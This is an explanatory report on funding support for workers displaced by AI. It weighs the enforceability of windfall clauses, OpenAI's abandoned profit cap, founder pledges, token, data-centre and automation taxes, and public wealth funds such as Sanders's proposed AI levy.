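The usual remedy is damages, with which the court tries to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. When the loss depends on something that might have happened, the court estimates the chance, but it ignores chances that it considers "remote speculation". Once the company has made windfall profits and missed a payment, this isn't much of a problem, because the accounts show how much it owes. But if the company breaks the contract earlier, for example by selling the technology in bad faith, the distributor has to persuade a judge that the company was about to earn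 more than 1% of the world's output. The company will deny it, and it holds most of the evidence.

The court could instead order the company to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. Bridge gives three reasons why it might refuse:

- The clause is a promise to pay money, so the judge may think damages are good enough.
- English courts don't order performance of a promise for which the other side gave nothing in return.
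- They won't force a company to break a deal with an outside buyer who acted in good faith, so a sale of the technology could put it out of reach.

Bridge concludes that a rational company would usually break the contract. For example, suppose a company privately believes it has an 80% chance of a windfall starting next year. If the windfall comes, it will owe $251 billion a year forever, which is worth $2.51 trillion today at a 10% discount rate. Keeping the promise therefore costs 0.8 × $2.51 trillion, or about $2.01 trillion, in expectation. If the company breaks the contract now, it pays $10 billion in legal fees plus whatever the court awards.

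| Company's choice | Distributor's chance of winning | Chance of a windfall that the court accepts | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | – | – | $2.01 trillion |
| Break it | 60% | None ("remote speculation") | $10 billion |
| Break it | 60% | 5% | $85 billion |
| Break it | 60% | 80% | $1.21 trillion |
| Break it | 100% | 80% | $2.02 trillion |

Breaking the promise costs the company more than keeping it only in the last row, where the distributor is certain to win in court and the judge is as optimistic about the technology as the company's engineers.

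Bridge acknowledges that this leaves out the company's reputation, its employees' goodwill, political risk, and the possibility that its leaders want to keep their word. These could matter a lot, but in the third row they would have to outweigh a saving of about $1.9 trillion. Political risk might be the most important, because a company that had just broken a public promise to share its profits would be an easy target for a special tax.

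Better drafting could help somewhat. The contract could provide for a panel of experts to estimate the chance of a windfall, but the company would push to appoint sceptics, and it would know more about its own technology than the panel did. The contract could also state that both sides agree a windfall is not remote speculation. Bridge thinks an English court would probably treat that statement as a disguised penalty and ignore it, because it could leave the company owing billions over profits that might never have come.

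Bridge's most promising suggestion is to promise shares instead of cash. English courts consider some kinds of shares unique, so money isn't an adequate substitute and a judge is more likely to order the company to hand them over. If the company is publicly listed, the contract should create a special class of shares that nobody can buy on the market.

It is stronger still if the distributor receives the shares at the start, because the company then has no later payment to refuse. Holding shares also defeats the scheme in Bridge's example, because when the company hands the buyer's shares to its own shareholders, the distributor gets its portion too. If the contract gives all shareholders equal rights, the company can't withhold dividends from the distributor without withholding them from the others.

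That last condition conflicts with another part of the 2020 proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors will prefer companies that haven't signed, so their proposal would let a signatory issue new shares with a stronger claim on windfall profits than the distributor's. The company could use this power to make the distributor's shares nearly worthless. A share-based clause therefore needs a limit on how many such shares the company can issue.

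### What AI companies have promised so far

No major AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause, but OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019. It began as a nonprofit but needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a company under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors. According to OpenAI (2019), first-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would own any returns above the cap. If a $10 million investment returned $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later investors to accept lower ones.

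OpenAI's cap bound the company and the investors and employees who signed its paperwork. The nonprofit's board was responsible for enforcing it. Three of the eight directors worked for the company, but only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees. This was a fairly strong arrangement on paper, but OpenAI said from the beginning that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

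According to the post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI hadn't acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times the investment after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty.

In 2025, OpenAI dropped the cap altogether. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote to employees that the cap made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. In 2020, he had been more worried about one company dominating. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the restructuring, quotes him saying that a successful AGI company might capture all future value in the universe, and that this was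 "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

OpenAI removed the limit just as it was becoming valuable to the public, and Altman's later explanation is a little odd. If no company is going to dominate, a high enough cap never takes effect and costs investors nothing. OpenAI could have raised the cap and kept it for the extreme case. Investors may simply have disliked the complexity, and OpenAI had grown so fast that the earliest ones could hit their caps without the company earning anything like a windfall.

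The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares instead. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company when the restructuring closed in October 2025, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The new arrangement is a better deal for the public if OpenAI has ordinary success, but probably a much worse one if it earns a windfall. Suppose investors' capped claims had added up to $1 trillion. If the company is worth $1.25 trillion, the cap would leave the nonprofit $250 billion, while a 26% stake is worth $325 billion. If the company is worth $10 trillion, the cap would leave the nonprofit $9 trillion, while the stake is worth $2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant adds. Still, 26% of profits is more than the illustrative windfall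 brackets would take until a company's profits reached about 13% of gross world product.

The Foundation already owns its shares, so it doesn't have to sue to get them. Each time OpenAI sells new shares to investors, the Foundation's percentage shrinks, but so do those of the other existing shareholders. A weakness is that much the same people run both organisations. The Foundation appoints the company's board. At the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on that board, and one more was due to leave it within a year. The Foundation's board unanimously approved the terms under which it gave up the cap, but an independent distributor might have asked for more.

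Outsiders had some influence. The attorney general of Delaware legally represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but abandoned that plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Their intervention preserved the nonprofit's control but not the profit cap. O'Keefe and colleagues note that attorneys general usually have poor incentives to sue charities, so this was more enforcement than a donor might expect.

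OpenAI also signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). A San Francisco court can enforce it, and it ends only if both sides agree. It requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's control or mission. But it lets the nonprofit's board give up the special shares that carry its control. In San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, critics call the nonprofit's control nominal and say there are several ways the company could end up in charge. The memorandum doesn't specify how much the nonprofit has to spend each year, or on whom.

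So far, the OpenAI Foundation has spent little compared with what it owns. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of that year. Its grantmaking has since sped up. 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months before December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million. Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), which announced the restructuring, set out an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, but did not include support for displaced workers among those initial priorities.

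*Fortune* reported in October 2026 that each of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. That is a far larger fraction than a company would owe under the illustrative windfall brackets, and the pledge doesn't depend on a windfall. But it binds only the founders and covers only their own shares.

Whether anyone could enforce the Anthropic founders' pledges depends on what the founders signed. O'Keefe and colleagues describe two existing models. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate more than half their wealth, isn't binding. The Founders Pledge is a contract that commits entrepreneurs to donate part of what they earn when they sell their shares. If the Anthropic pledges resemble the Giving Pledge, a founder could delay or back out and risk only their reputation. Even a binding pledge might let the founders choose which causes to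 support.

Anthropic has also promised an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026). The money will go to an Economic Futures Research Fund, which will pay for research trials and evaluations of promising public policies. Anthropic gave few details when it announced the fund in June 2026. Unless it has signed a contract with an outside body, nobody else can insist on the full amount or stop it from changing the fund's purpose. Researchers could enforce any grant agreements they had with the fund. Someone who loses a job to AI would probably receive money from the fund only by taking part in one of its trials.

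## Paying through taxes on AI

A tax can reach companies that would never sign a windfall clause, and it can raise money before anyone earns a windfall. But *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief from the research organisation RAND (Wenger and colleagues, 2026), reports that about two-thirds of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Displacement therefore reduces revenue just as more people need support.

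### How much revenue is at risk

Wenger and colleagues estimate that AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, and that highly paid workers such as lawyers, software developers and financial professionals would be hit hardest. This matters for tax revenue because high earners pay a larger share of their income in tax. For example, a bank might replace an in-house lawyer earning $300,000 with an AI system that costs a tenth as much. If the lawyer is single and has no other income, the job generates about $100,000 in income and payroll taxes at 2026 rates, including the bank's share. If the bank keeps the saving as profit, the 21% corporate tax raises only about $60,000. Replacing a claims handler earning $60,000 in the same way reduces revenue much less, from about $14,200 to $12,300. Shareholders may later pay some more tax on dividends or when they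 sell their shares.

The RAND researchers build four scenarios that differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at close to cost. The table draws on Price and Suresh (2026), *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, the longer report behind the brief.

| | Monopoly prices for AI | AI sold near cost |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find similar jobs | A shock like a recession, then wage taxes recover and AI profits bring in extra corporate tax | Wage taxes recover, but falling prices reduce profits and the tax on them |
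| They don't find new jobs | Most of the lost wages become profit, which the government taxes at about half the rate | Wages and profits both shrink |

The bottom right is the worst case for the government, although consumers get very cheap goods and services. Neither a tax on unusually high profits nor a windfall clause would raise anything there.

Wenger and colleagues recommend reforms that raise the demand for labour and bring in revenue that doesn't depend on wages. Price and Suresh suggest relying more on corporate taxes and excise taxes, which apply to particular products or activities, and stopping companies from moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. If cheap AI lowers prices across the economy, they would cautiously use monetary or fiscal policy to support spending. If a few companies earn windfall profits, they would consider regulation, special taxes or even nationalisation.

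Revenue might also grow, because AI could make the economy much larger. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) highlights the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which the labour share drops from 60% to 45.2% by 2030 but output is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI. Workers as a group then earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. The next table shows what this could mean for revenue if the government takes 25% of wages and 12.5% of profits. These round numbers roughly match RAND's finding that corporate rates would have to double to equal the rates on labour.

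| | Output | Wages | Profits | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Labour share of 45.2%, output up 32.4% | 132.4 | 59.8 | 72.6 | 24 |
| Labour share of 45.2%, no extra output | 100 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 18.2 |

At these rates, output must grow by about 10% to make up for the lower labour share. RAND's warning is therefore most convincing if AI replaces workers faster than it expands the economy.

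Most budget forecasts that include strong growth are fairly optimistic. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue by 2030, though less if the gains go mainly to owners of capital. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) models the next three decades. Gordon and Patel, summarising its results in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, report that AI lowers federal debt by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP in every scenario. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to those at the top. Even then, debt ends up near 126% of GDP in 2056, compared with 101% today.

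The think tank ITIF (2026) goes further, arguing that the labour share would have to fall almost implausibly far before tax revenue declined. It points out that, by one economy-wide measure, the share mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023. But that record covers only past technologies.

Workers displaced by AI could struggle even if the federal budget stayed healthy. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, a column on the paper by Dynan and colleagues, describes a case in which other people's extra work makes up for the work displaced people no longer do. The economy and the federal debt stay the same, but the people who lost their jobs may face years of lower pay and worse health. Congress would still have to decide where to get the money for a transition fund.

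### What a government could tax

| Tax on | What the government measures | Who pays first | Who probably bears the cost | A way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess profits | Profit above a normal return on investment | The company | Its shareholders | Book the profits in another country |
| AI use | Tokens, or the money customers spend on them | The AI supplier | Business users and their customers, if suppliers compete | Buy from abroad or run a private model |
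| Data centres | Electricity, computing power or equipment | The operator | Its customers, including some who use no AI | Build in another country |
| Automated labour | Tasks that move from people to machines | The employer | The employer's owners and customers | Start a new company that never hires |
| Capital gains | The rise in an asset's value when the owner sells | The investor | Mostly the investor | Don't sell |

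An excess-profits tax is the tax most similar to a windfall clause, but it can apply at a much lower threshold. Suppose a company has invested $200 billion and the law treats 8% a year as a normal return. If the company earns $50 billion in a year, $34 billion counts as excess, and a 30% tax raises $10.2 billion. The same company would owe nothing under the illustrative windfall brackets. Because the tax exempts the normal return, it shouldn't discourage investors or make AI more expensive. Gordon and Patel agree that a tax on a true windfall has this advantage, but they warn that windfalls are hard to capture under current tax rules and that substantial revenue may be years away.

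A windfall is also hard to tell from the reward for a risky bet. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail, and the tenth becomes worth $150 billion. Overall, the investors have gained $50 billion on $100 billion, which is fairly ordinary over five or six years. But a tax authority that looks only at the winner sees a gain of $140 billion on $10 billion. If it treats $135 billion of that as excess and takes half, the investors are left with $82.5 billion, less than they put in. Deductions for failed investments could solve this but would reduce revenue somewhat.

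A special tax on AI profits is also hard to apply because large technology companies profit from many other things. If AI improves a search engine's advertising, nobody can say exactly how much of the profit comes from AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes the opposite problem with a general corporate tax, which would fall equally on profits that have nothing to do with AI.

Taxing capital gains doesn't require a definition of AI. When a founder sells a $1 billion stake that cost $1 million, the top federal rate of 23.8% brings in about $238 million. If the founder keeps the shares until death, the heirs owe no income tax on that gain, though estate tax may apply. A rule known as step-up in basis treats the shares' value on the day the founder died as the heirs' purchase price. Gordon and Patel's options include ending this rule and raising tax rates on corporate profits and capital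 gains. They report that if the gains from AI were taxed at the same rates as ordinary income, federal debt would fall below its current share of GDP.

ITIF objects that higher taxes on capital reduce the return on investment, so companies invest less. Workers would then bear some of the cost, because they would have less equipment and be less productive. This objection applies much more to a tax on ordinary returns than to one on windfalls. The more practical difficulty for a transition fund is timing. Investors choose when to sell, and they tend to have smaller gains in a bad year for the stock market, which may also be a bad year for jobs.

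### The token tax bill

AI models process text in short pieces called tokens, often a word or part of one. AI companies usually charge business customers by the million tokens, so a tax on tokens looks easy to collect. On 7 August 2026, Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would use a token tax to fund a new federal agency that creates jobs.

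Under the bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a large AI company would owe the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies. These starting rates would rise with unemployment. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the tax would cover companies that develop, modify or sell access to large general-purpose models, and it would start a year after the bill became law. The House referred the bill to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means, according to U.S. Congress records. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

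For a company that sells all its tokens, the revenue calculation gives the larger bill. On $10 billion of AI sales, it would owe $300 million at 3% of revenue, but $200 million at 2% of the tokens' value. The token calculation matters for companies that use their own AI or give it away. Suppose a search company processes tokens worth $20 billion for its own free products but sells only $5 billion of AI services. It would owe $400 million under the token calculation and $150 million under the revenue one. However, someone has to estimate the market value of tokens the company never sells, and the company has good reason to argue for a low figure.

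The bill taxes a percentage of the tokens' value. This is much better than a fixed charge per token because AI prices tend to fall quickly, and a fixed charge that looks modest today could soon exceed the price.

| Price per million tokens | Fixed charge of $0.50 | 2% charge |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 10% of the price | $0.10 |
| $0.50 | 100% of the price | $0.01 |
| $0.05 | 1,000% of the price | $0.001 |

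A fixed charge would also be a larger share of the price of the cheapest models, so small businesses and students might pay a far higher rate than a bank using the best model available. A percentage tax stays in proportion to the price, but its revenue depends on how much people spend. If the price drops by 90% and customers buy only five times as many tokens, both spending and tax revenue fall by half.

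An AI company could also reduce what it owes under a fixed charge per token by changing how its software divides text. If it used longer tokens, it could process the same document with fewer of them and owe less tax. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, one expert says that it is hard even to define a token, and that a government that can't identify what it is taxing is "in trouble". Taxing the tokens' value mostly avoids this problem, since customers care about the answer and would pay about the same for it however many tokens it took.

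### Who ends up paying

The AI company sends the money to the government, but it may recover the cost from its customers. For example, an insurer might use AI to replace 200 claims handlers who each earned $60,000, or $12 million in total. If many suppliers sell similar AI for about $1.2 million, a tenth of the old wage bill, none of them can absorb a 3% tax for long. The price rises by about $36,000, which the insurer pays or passes on to its policyholders. If a single supplier charges $11.9 million, the tax comes to $357,000, but the supplier can't raise its price by much before human workers become cheaper, so its shareholders bear most of the tax.

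Neither outcome gets the claims handlers their jobs back. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) says the tax would save jobs by helping to offset the tax break companies get when they automate. That break exists because employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on software. For this insurer, it is worth $918,000 a year. If suppliers compete, the bill's starting rate would offset $36,000 of that. Offsetting all of it would take a tax of about 77% on AI.

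So at its starting rates, the bill is mainly a way to raise money. It would raise $3 billion from every $100 billion of AI sales, or $3,000 for each of a million displaced workers, which is useful but not enough to replace their wages. Some people in the industry would accept a higher rate. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, told Osmonbekov that the company was willing to pay a 10% token tax.

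The economist Raghuram Rajan would start a token tax low and raise it as the government learns how companies react. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, he suggests pairing it with a tax credit for training workers. An employer could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker stayed employed, even at another company. The government could let employers use the credit only against their token tax. An insurer that retrained its claims handlers and helped them find work would then pay less than one that simply dismissed them.

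The easiest way for a company to avoid a token tax may be to run its own AI instead of buying tokens. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that a tax on AI bought from outside suppliers would push companies to build their own, and proposes an excise on data centres to cover AI that companies run themselves. A smaller company could also download an open model and run it on its own computers. Casar's bill might not cover that company if it doesn't modify the model or sell access to it.

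### Data centres and their energy

Data centres are easier to locate than tokens, and their electricity use is metered. In August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden proposed limiting the tax benefits for new data centres and charging a new excise, with some of the money going to displaced workers. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for taxes on AI companies based partly on the energy their data centres use, and would invest the proceeds in workers. When Osmonbekov reported on these plans at the start of September, Wyden's was a published proposal and Warren's a call for a tax, while Casar's was already a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders also has a bill, but it would take shares in the largest AI companies.

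A tax on electricity is badly targeted as a tax on displacement, though it makes sense as a way to pay for new power lines or reduce pollution. A data centre might also run a hospital's records or stream films, and the operator would pass the tax on to those customers too. A new chip that does twice as much work per unit of electricity would halve the tax on replacing a claims handler. Gordon and Patel argue that taxing the computing power developers use to train models has similar problems, because it discourages the training that makes models better and raises less as training becomes more efficient.

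Operators can't easily move a finished data centre, but they can build the next one elsewhere. The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* notes that data centres already contribute a lot to local governments and that badly designed taxes can drive them away. An American insurer could then use AI running in Canada, and the US would lose the tax without saving the claims handlers' jobs. A tax on sales to American customers avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where the computers are. But it requires foreign suppliers to register and pay, and Rajan notes that payments to them are harder to track.

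### Taxing automation itself

Taxing automated labour is the most direct way to charge companies for replacing people. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*, OpenAI has called for taxes on automated labour and on AI-driven returns to capital because shrinking payroll tax revenue threatens programmes such as Social Security. OpenAI did not answer when *Fortune* asked whether it supported the bills in Congress.

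It is hard to know what to tax. A government could try to extend payroll tax to machines, but *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that an AI "worker" has no obvious pay to measure. Taxing each dismissal would be simpler, but a new insurer that used AI from the start and never hired a claims handler would owe nothing, while an older competitor that dismissed 200 claims handlers would pay for all of them.

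Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that an automation tax is worthwhile because companies will otherwise automate more than is good even for their own shareholders. They reason that workers are also customers. A company that lays off workers keeps all the savings, but other companies lose most of the revenue when those workers spend less.

This example of the model uses one set of the paper's numbers, converted to dollars. Seven identical companies sell the same kind of product. Each pays $100 in wages for a task that AI can do for $30, so automating it saves $70. A displaced worker replaces 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and is left $70 poorer. Workers spend half their income on the seven companies' products, so sales drop by $35 in total, or $5 for each company. The company that automated the task is $65 better off, while its six rivals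 lose $30 between them.

Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so the model adds a cost that rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. A company acting alone keeps going until the next task costs $65 to automate, which happens at 65% of its tasks. If all seven decided together, they would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35%. In symbols,

share automated by each company alone = (s − ℓ/N) / k

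share automated if they decide together = (s − ℓ) / k

where s is the saving per task ($70), ℓ is the total loss of sales per task ($35), N is the number of companies (7) and k is the cost of automating the hardest task ($100).

| | Tasks automated | Change in profit per original job | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | – | 100% |
| Companies decide together | 35% | +$6.13 | 75.5% |
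| Each decides alone | 65% | +$1.63 | 54.5% |

Both groups do worse when companies decide alone. No company can fix this by holding back, because it would still lose sales from its rivals' layoffs and would give up its own savings. An agreement to hold back would be hard to sustain, because each company would profit from cheating and rivals can't easily see how much it has automated. The gap is also wider in industries with more competitors. A monopolist would bear the whole $35 itself and stop at 35%.

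Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would charge each company for the sales its rivals lose:

tax per automated task = ℓ(1 − 1/N) = $35 × 6/7 = $30

With the tax, automating a task is worth $35 to the company, so it stops at 35%. A tax on profits wouldn't change how much the company automates, because if 65% automation gives it the highest profit, it also gives the highest profit after the government takes 30%. The same logic suggests that a windfall clause, which also takes a share of profits, wouldn't slow automation. A universal basic income doesn't change the decision either, because it raises sales by the same amount whatever a company does. Wage insurance and successful retraining help in the model, because displaced workers then cut their spending by less. The automation tax could pay for both, and the right rate would fall as workers recovered more of their income.

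### How far to trust the model

The result holds only if displaced workers don't fully recover their income. If their new jobs paid as well as the old ones, sales wouldn't fall and there would be nothing to correct, and if the new jobs paid better, companies would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting income losses, so the assumption is reasonable, at least for a while.

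They also assume that owners spend none of their profits on the companies' products. If owners spent half of their profits on these products, each company would automate 61% of its tasks instead of 65%, which is still far above 35%.

The assumption about what workers buy matters much more. Workers in the example spend half their income on the products of seven companies in one industry. Households spend far less than that on insurance, for example. If the figure is 5%, the gap almost disappears, because each company automates 69.5% of its tasks when it decides alone and the companies would choose 66.5% if they decided together.

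Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that modeling a single industry understates the problem, because dismissed workers also spend less on everything else. That is right, but central banks and governments try to prevent a fall in spending across the whole economy. If lower interest rates or government spending made up for the sales lost to automation, companies would not impose losses on each other. Their model leaves out any such response. They acknowledge that it also measures everything in money, so it misses part of the benefit when AI makes goods cheaper.

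The model predicts that mass layoffs will coincide with falling profits, but profits per unit of output at American nonfinancial corporations grew strongly over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement hasn't yet reached the scale at which the effect would show up. For now, the model is a good reason to watch profits in competitive industries such as customer support, but a weak basis for setting a tax rate. The choice of rate matters because a $30 tax on $30 of AI doubles its price, while Casar's bill would initially add 90 cents.

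### Slower adoption, or adoption abroad

The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computing power could slow innovation, reduce productivity gains and make America less competitive. At the starting rates in Casar's bill, this seems exaggerated. A company that can cut its costs by 90% won't be deterred by a 3% tax on the remaining 10%. But for the same reason, the bill would save few jobs. As Gordon and Patel explain, a tax high enough to slow AI reduces the activity it taxes and gives up some of the gains from AI, while a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow it.

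A high rate would also fall on AI that helps workers. Rajan cites the economist David Autor's example of a nurse practitioner who can diagnose and treat more illnesses with medical AI. The clinic would pay the same tax per token as the insurer that dismissed its claims handlers. Rajan adds that if AI lets companies cut prices, they may sell enough more to need extra staff. Many companies also have yet to adopt AI. In May 2026, only 20% of American firms with fewer than 20 employees used it, compared with 37% of those with at least 250.

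In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would distinguish between AI services that people consume and AI that businesses use as productive capital. A tax on a $20 chatbot subscription would be fine, but a tax on AI that designs drugs or runs a factory could make the whole economy less productive. The drawback for displaced workers is that an AI system that replaces claims handlers would probably count as productive capital and escape the tax, so a government that followed this advice would have to raise the money to help them elsewhere.

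Competition from abroad is a more serious objection to an automation tax than to a small token tax. If American insurers paid $30 in tax for each $30 they spent on AI and foreign insurers didn't, customers could switch to the foreign ones, and the claims handlers would lose their jobs anyway. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this and suggest international coordination or a border charge like those in climate policy, where importers pay for the carbon emitted in making their goods. A border charge on automation would be harder to run, because customs officers would need to know how much of a foreign company's work AI had done.

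For raising money, broader taxes on capital income look better than any of the special taxes on AI. They apply to the insurer's profits as well as the AI company's, and they don't require anyone to count tokens or decide which jobs AI has replaced. But displaced workers would have no particular claim on the revenue, which Congress could spend on anything. Casar's bill would at least put the money in a trust fund.

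## Paying through public ownership of AI companies

A government can also raise money from AI by owning shares in AI companies, which entitle it to the same payments as other shareholders. A public wealth fund, often called a sovereign wealth fund, is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services. About seven in ten Americans surveyed in June 2026 thought the government should make AI companies hand half their stock to such a fund, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026).

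### How shares become payments

A share produces cash only when the company pays a dividend or the owner sells. Fast-growing AI companies tend to spend whatever they earn on chips and data centres, so a fund that owns only their shares may have to sell some every year to make payments. It can keep doing this if the remaining shares gain value fast enough. For example, if the fund's investments gain 7% a year on average and consumer prices rise by 3%, the fund can pay out about 4% of its value each year without shrinking in real terms.

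At that rate, a $2 trillion fund pays out $80 billion a year, or about $300 for each of 270 million American adults. The table shows how large a fund would have to be to pay more.

| Who receives payments | Payment per person | Cost per year | Fund needed at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million adults | $300 | $81 billion | $2 trillion |
| 270 million adults | $16,000 | $4.3 trillion | $108 trillion |
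| 270 million adults | $30,000 | $8.1 trillion | $203 trillion |
| 1 million displaced workers | $30,000 | $30 billion | $750 billion |
| 10 million displaced workers | $30,000 | $300 billion | $7.5 trillion |

Paying everyone even $16,000 a year, roughly the federal poverty line for someone living alone, would take a fund worth nearly a year of the world's output. At today's prices, AI companies could not fill a fund large enough to pay everyone a living income. Replacing the pay of a few million displaced workers is much more realistic, but someone would have to decide who counts as displaced.

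Shares usually carry votes too. A fund with a large stake can help choose a company's directors, so the law that creates the fund has to settle who casts those votes and for what purpose.

### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in the Permanent Fund since 1976. Schena puts the fund at $91 billion. It has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and the 2026 payment is $1,200. The amount varies a lot. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill from U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders that cites Alaska as a model, lists payments of $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023.

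Politics explains much of that variation. State law lets Alaska's legislature draw about 5% of the fund's five-year average value, and legislators decide how to divide the draw between dividends and the state budget. Paying $1,200 to each of about 740,000 Alaskans costs about $890 million, roughly a fifth of the draw.

Norway's oil fund is worth about $2 trillion, the same as the fund in the first row of the table, but Norway has only 5.6 million people. In a normal year, the government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value, or some $60 billion, through its ordinary budget rather than sending people cheques. The magazine Prospect describes the result as a lavish welfare state.

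| Fund | Value | Value per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil fund | about $2 trillion | $360,000 |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | $91 billion | $123,000 |
| Sanders's proposed fund | $7 trillion | $20,600 |
| 5% of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation | $42.6 billion | $125 |

Both oil funds owe their success partly to small populations. They also receive cash, which they can invest in almost anything. Norway's fund owns small stakes in thousands of foreign companies and may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any listed company. It gradually turns the country's risky dependence on oil into a broad set of investments. A fund that received AI shares and kept them would concentrate its investments in one industry.

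Ownership is also more contentious. The oil revenue came largely from resources the state already controlled, while AI shares belong to founders, employees, investors and, for listed companies, pension funds covering millions of people. Sanders's bill calls AI a "public resource" because developers built it from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. That is a decent argument for giving the public something, but it doesn't show that the right amount is half, since AI's value also depends on chips, electricity and engineers.

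### Sanders's 50% levy

In early June 2026, Sanders posted a video proposing that the public take half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Fortune (2026). The bill released later that month would instead tax any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or AI models above a certain size. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out that this threshold probably covers many companies besides the leading AI developers. Nvidia's chips, for example, would almost certainly count as AI computing equipment.

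Companies would pay the levy in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, so an investor who owned 10% would then own 5%. A company with other lines of business would first have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. It is hard to see how a company like Google, which runs AI throughout its search engine, would divide the two.

The bill also taxes every later issue of shares, including those that companies give to employees, although Sanders describes the tax as one-time. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the levy, with the fund owning half, and it raises $10 billion from new investors. The bill requires it to give the fund one new share for each share it sells. The company is now worth $110 billion, of which the fund owns $55 billion and the new investors $10 billion. The earlier private owners' stake has fallen from $50 billion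 to $45 billion, and the fund has gained the $5 billion they lost. AI companies raise enormous sums, so this rule would push them towards borrowing instead.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start with $7 trillion at current valuations. By comparison, the world's 100 major sovereign funds together hold over $15 trillion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The $7 trillion estimate seems to assume that share prices would not fall after the government took half of each company and joined its board. If they fell by 30%, the fund would be worth $4.9 trillion.

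According to Sanders's office, a 5% yearly payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million people. But those checks would use up the whole payout, leaving nothing for health care, education and housing, which the bill also mentions as uses for the money. Congress would have to approve the spending each year and decide how to split it, and displaced workers would have no special claim to a share.

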